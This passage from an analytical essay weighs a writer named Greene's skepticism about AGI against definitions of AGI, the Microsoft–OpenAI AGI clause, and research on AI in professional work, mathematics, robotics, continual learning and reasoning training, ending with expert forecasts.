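In the third essay, Greene imagined companies, scientists and governments disagreeing about whether AGI existed. He asked what would happen if President Biden declared the age of AGI and the European Union saw no evidence for it. He had recently made a similar complaint about AI research papers, and wanted them overseen by a body modelled on the one that runs American college sports.

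Definitions of AGI did exist. Greene himself had quoted OpenAI's in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But the field had not agreed on one, and the definitions added since have not brought much more agreement.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating systems on a scale instead of asking whether or not they are AGI. A system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. They rated ChatGPT an "emerging" AGI, one level below competent. They did not say which tasks a test should include.

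Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) did choose the tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. Their standard was the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and made each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, an ability Greene's tennis-playing robot would need. A model with that gap could still score up to 90% by doing well on the other nine abilities, but under Greene's definition those strengths could not make up for it.

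Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, by contrast, had announced in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They argued that the leading language models could handle a wide range of subjects, languages and tasks, including some their makers had not planned for, and that this generality mattered most. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but general-purpose. Depending on the definition, then, the ChatGPT of 2023, whose paying users had GPT-4, was an AGI, an emerging AGI or about a quarter of the way to being one.

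This confusion makes AGI a convenient term for marketing, because a company can promise AGI and later choose a definition it has met. But it doesn't show that AGI is a marketing term. No governing body declared the arrival of powered flight either, and the Smithsonian Institution and the Wright brothers' supporters argued for decades over who had built the first machine capable of it, even though aeroplanes were already flying. People can disagree about a word and still agree about what a machine does, provided somebody has tested it.

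The best evidence for Greene's view on this point appeared after he wrote. Microsoft's early agreements with OpenAI gave it rights to the company's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that was. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial threshold, under which OpenAI would have AGI once it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. A profit target doesn't measure how a machine learns. The agreements also gave each company a reason to dispute the other's verdict, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft from denying it. Greene had joked about Microsoft calling nonsense on somebody's "Eureka!", and such a dispute had become a serious contractual risk.

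OpenAI and Microsoft revised the terms of their partnership in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if the panel confirmed the claim. The panel was close to the authority Greene had said was missing, but it was part of an arrangement between two businesses, and they did not say in their announcement what the experts would look for.

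### Greene, Bender and Hanna

Some critics think the search for a better definition is a mistake. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute objects, much as Greene does, that the industry presents AGI as the next step after language models with little proof of how large a step it would be. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who once worked on Google's Ethical AI team, go much further in their book *The AI Con* (2025). In their view, "artificial intelligence" is itself a marketing term that lumps together unrelated kinds of automation and makes them all sound cleverer than they are. They also reject the idea that general intelligence is a single quantity that a person or machine could have more or less of, and they trace the history of measuring it to eugenics and race science.

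Bender and Hanna therefore have no reason to ask when AGI will arrive, but Greene asked repeatedly and wanted the answer to be soon. In Undark he invited readers to imagine a machine with a person's intellect and a dog's loyalty, and said it would be "huge for humanity". He complained that companies were selling an inferior substitute for AGI, which he thought was worth having, whereas Bender and Hanna think AGI was never a real thing.

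Greene, Bender and Hanna all accuse the labs of hype, so their two positions are easy to confuse, but different evidence bears on each. If a robot learned tennis in the way Greene described, he would have to admit that somebody had built what he was waiting for. Bender and Hanna could agree that the robot played well and still deny that "general intelligence" was a sensible name for its ability.

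## How do his claims stand after the advances since 2022?

ChatGPT came out six months after Greene's Undark essay, and it does not seem to have changed his mind much. In *Scientists say they've eliminated a major AI bottleneck*, a November 2025 Live Science article about a new optical chip, he remarked that faith in scaling was so common in some circles that you could buy T-shirts reading "scaling is all you need". He contrasted this with the view of Yann LeCun, Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, that LLMs will never become AGI however large they get. He also described AGI as "smarter than humans" and able to learn independently of its training data. This is a stricter definition than his 2022 one, which only required AGI to learn as well as a person.

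The Center for AGI Investigations, which Greene co-founded, was blunter. In April 2025 it posted that LLMs were "too stupid to be useful for professional work", and that putting them in robots would not solve embodiment, the problem of getting a machine to act competently through a body. Greene may not have written those posts, but they turn his argument about learning into testable claims.

### Professional work

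The claim about professional work was already too strong when the Center made it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher.

The Center had a better case for skilled programmers. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran an experiment in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

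The tools then improved quickly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), another METR team timed skilled people on software tasks and worked out the task length at which models succeeded half the time. For the best model of March 2025, that was about 50 minutes, and the length had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, three more doublings would bring it to six hours and 40 minutes by December 2026. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has been a little faster than the trend.

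Much professional work lacks the clear goals of those tasks. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Reviewers compared the results with the freelancers' work and judged that a client would have accepted the best agent's work in only 2.5% of the projects. Agents often handed in incomplete work or damaged files.

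Greene could fairly quote that figure, but it doesn't support the Center's claim, because an agent can be useful without being able to take over a whole project. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on shorter, clearly specified tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals who compared the results blind judged the best model's work at least as good as an expert's in just under half of cases. Newer models are considerably more capable than the ones in either test.

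### Problems nobody had solved

Results in mathematics are harder for Greene to explain. If a deep learning model is a librarian who knows only what is on the shelves, it should not be able to discover something new to mathematicians. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reported such a discovery in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models*. Their system, FunSearch, worked on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid three points wide in every dimension without any three lying on a line. A language model wrote short programs to build such sets, another program scored the results, and the best programs went back into the prompt. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the previous record was 496. AI has advanced much further in mathematics since then.

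Greene might reply that the machines only combined definitions and techniques that were already in the literature, but the same objection would apply to most mathematicians, who also build proofs from things they have read.

FunSearch made a huge number of attempts, but it built new programs from the ones that had scored best so far. Blind search, as in the infinite monkeys comparison, therefore doesn't explain the result either.

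Still, mathematics suits machines unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a system can try many approaches and find out which ones worked without waiting for a person or the physical world. Nobody can check a research strategy that way. Greene also expected an AGI to be able to take up tennis, and proving theorems doesn't teach that kind of skill.

### Robots

When the Center dismissed LLMs in robots, many engineers had similar doubts. A researcher interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter* described a robot that sometimes became confused and stopped, though she still thought it did better than it could have with conventional programming. Another expert objected that LLMs are not "grounded", meaning they lack the context needed for physical problems such as opening a jar.

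Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google had already tried to supply that context in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). They connected a language model to a robot with a set of short skills, such as picking up a sponge. At each step, the language model estimated how much each skill would help with the request, and a second model estimated whether the robot could perform it from its current position. The robot then performed the skill with the highest combined score. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of steps for 84% of 101 requests and carried it out for 74%. But the language model only did the planning, and the movements were trained separately, so this doesn't show that an LLM can solve embodiment by itself.

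Newer systems produce the movements too. In 2025 Google DeepMind's engineers fine-tuned Gemini Robotics, which they had built on the company's Gemini language models, on eight new tasks. With at most 100 demonstrations per task, it succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of them. Gato had needed 500 demonstrations, plus simulated ones, to stack blocks in a different order. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but both models needed human demonstrations.

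DeepMind has built something close to Greene's tennis player. For *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), David D'Ambrosio and colleagues recorded how balls moved when people played, and used the recordings to set up practice in simulation, where the robot learned its strokes by trial and error. They then recorded the robot playing real opponents and used those recordings for the next round of practice. In 29 matches against people it had not played before, the robot beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, and lost to all the advanced ones.

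A deep learning system did get better at a racket sport partly by playing it. But the engineers had built the whole apparatus for table tennis and divided the game into separate skills for the system. Greene wanted a machine that could learn such a sport without a team of roboticists, and then learn the violin the same way.

IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* lists disputed questions about the term AGI, including whether AGI needs a body and whether a machine must learn from as little data as a person does.

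### Learning from little data

Greene's 2026 Live Science article on the subject, *Acing this new AI exam*, describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in more than 100 subjects. Its makers tried each proposed question on existing models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.3% at launch, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields. o1's score was low partly because the makers had picked questions that models got wrong, so the rise looks steeper than it would on an ordinary exam.

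Greene quoted the exam makers' warning that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI. He also quoted the neuroscientist Manuel Schottdorf, who called doing well on the exam necessary but not sufficient for true intelligence. On Greene's 2022 definition, it isn't necessary either, because people can learn tennis even though almost nobody could pass a PhD-level exam in 100 subjects. Greene doesn't revisit his guess of the 2100s or offer a new date in the article.

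It briefly mentions a result that matters more to his argument. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet and colleagues. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People who tried the puzzles averaged about 60%. Greene took the high score as a sign that it is hard for such tests to rule out memorisation. But Chollet's team designed each puzzle around a rule the solver would not have met before, and kept the test puzzles off the internet. Inferring a rule from three examples is much closer to what Greene meant by learning than answering the exam's question about the name of Jason's maternal great-grandfather.

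A larger example of learning from little data involves Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2024 Google put a Kalamang grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences into the prompt of Gemini 1.5. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, though it did worse in the other direction. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, that nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences and hardly any from the grammatical explanations.

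Models can also fail where a child succeeds. The philosopher Raphaël Millière told Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) about an image generator that could draw a pelican riding a bicycle but, when asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, kept drawing the pelican on top. A seven-year-old girl drew the reversed scene correctly straight away. Millière concluded that general intelligence might need better algorithms for learning from sparse data. One drawing is weak evidence for that. The girl had been looking at the world for seven years, but she had seen far fewer pictures than are used to train an image generator.

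### Keeping what it learns

The University of Sydney opinion piece *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues that people learn continuously from experience while language models "don't really learn". That is too sweeping, since a model can pick up some Kalamang from its prompt. The claim is fairer once the conversation ends, because the model doesn't retain the Kalamang.

One approach is to train the model on each new thing it reads. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried a version of this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote its own study notes, such as a list of implications, and was then fine-tuned on them. Afterwards it answered questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers rewarded the model for notes that led to better answers, so it gradually learned to write more useful ones. Training on the passage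 alone had given 33.5% correct answers. Training on the model's own notes raised this to 47%, slightly more than training on notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

This is a deep learning system that makes its own training data and stores what it learns, which is nearly what Greene said such systems could not do. But when the researchers gave it one passage after another, it got worse at the old ones as it learned new ones, a long-standing problem called catastrophic forgetting.

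Engineers usually avoid the problem by letting an agent write notes in a file and read them next time. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel criticized this approach by comparing it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and giving written advice to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Notes work well for facts and procedures, such as where a company keeps its files, but badly for anything that takes practice, such as tennis.

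### Was it scale?

AI companies have changed several things at once since 2022, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from making models bigger, though a few comparisons help.

Much of the early progress came from larger pre-training runs, as de Freitas would have predicted. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a set of exams before and after the later training that turned it into a helpful assistant. On the multiple-choice questions, it averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after, so nearly all of that ability came from pre-training.

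Two years later, the gains from size alone looked less impressive. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then. It scored 36.7% on a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, up from 9.3% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini scored 87.3%, and it was so much cheaper to run that OpenAI charged about a seventieth as much per input token.

The difference was reinforcement learning for reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, reasoning at length before each, and a program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then gets a relative score:

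advantage = (its points − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 answers out of 16 are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive scores more likely. In one experiment DeepSeek applied this training to a pre-trained model without using any worked solutions, and the model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71% with no change in the network's size.

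Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) doubted that this training adds new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the ones with the extra training, which suggested that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But they tested fairly small models, so their result may not apply to the largest systems.

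Models also improved when engineers let them use tools. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI reported that its Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 38.6% when it could run code and search the web. An agent uses tools many times in a row, choosing each step based on the result of the last one.

De Freitas's list from 2022 holds up better than his slogan. He asked for smarter memory, and prompts grew from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 to a million in Gemini 1.5. Reinforcement learning fits his "on/offline", since the model learns from its own attempts. He didn't mention tools, or letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Reasoning time became another thing to scale. Discussing o1 on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's researchers argued that combining more computing power in training with more when answering could raise the limit on performance.

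Greene had asked for a new conceptual approach, and these advances hardly fit that description. AlphaZero had learned from its own games in 2017, and in January 2022, four months before Gato, Google researchers had shown that LLMs do better when they write out their reasoning. The new systems are still deep neural networks that predict tokens. Gary Marcus nevertheless sees a retreat from scaling. The announcement for his talk, World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"* (2026), promised to explain why the "just scale it" hypothesis "is quietly being abandoned". He has a point if the hypothesis concerns only the size of the model and its training data. But companies replaced it with more deep learning, which supports de Freitas's case more than Greene's.

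### What do the experts expect?

In early 2025 most researchers agreed with Greene about scaling. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The phrase is vague, because a respondent could count reasoning models as a current approach or as a departure from one. The survey is also more than a year and a half old, and respondents might answer differently now.

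Some of the academics Barfield interviewed thought company leaders were exaggerating to justify their investments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested, less cynically, that people who are optimistic about present methods are more likely to work for the companies using them. If so, the executives may be sincere, but their confidence is still poor evidence because it reflects who joins these companies.

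Leaders of AI companies have been confident. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two (Fortune, 2026). With a month to go, the forecast about developers looks wrong, but AI's rapid advance in mathematics makes the one about research look much less far-fetched. That spring, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said the company was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI (Buntz, 2026), though it isn't clear what the percentage measures.

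Patel's view is more interesting because he used to share Greene's main objection. In 2025 he thought the lack of continual learning would delay AGI, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he said he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics. If he is right about AI research, the idea Greene thinks is missing is less of an obstacle, since AI could help look for it.

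The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040, which is late by the AI companies' standards but more than half a century before Greene's window begins.
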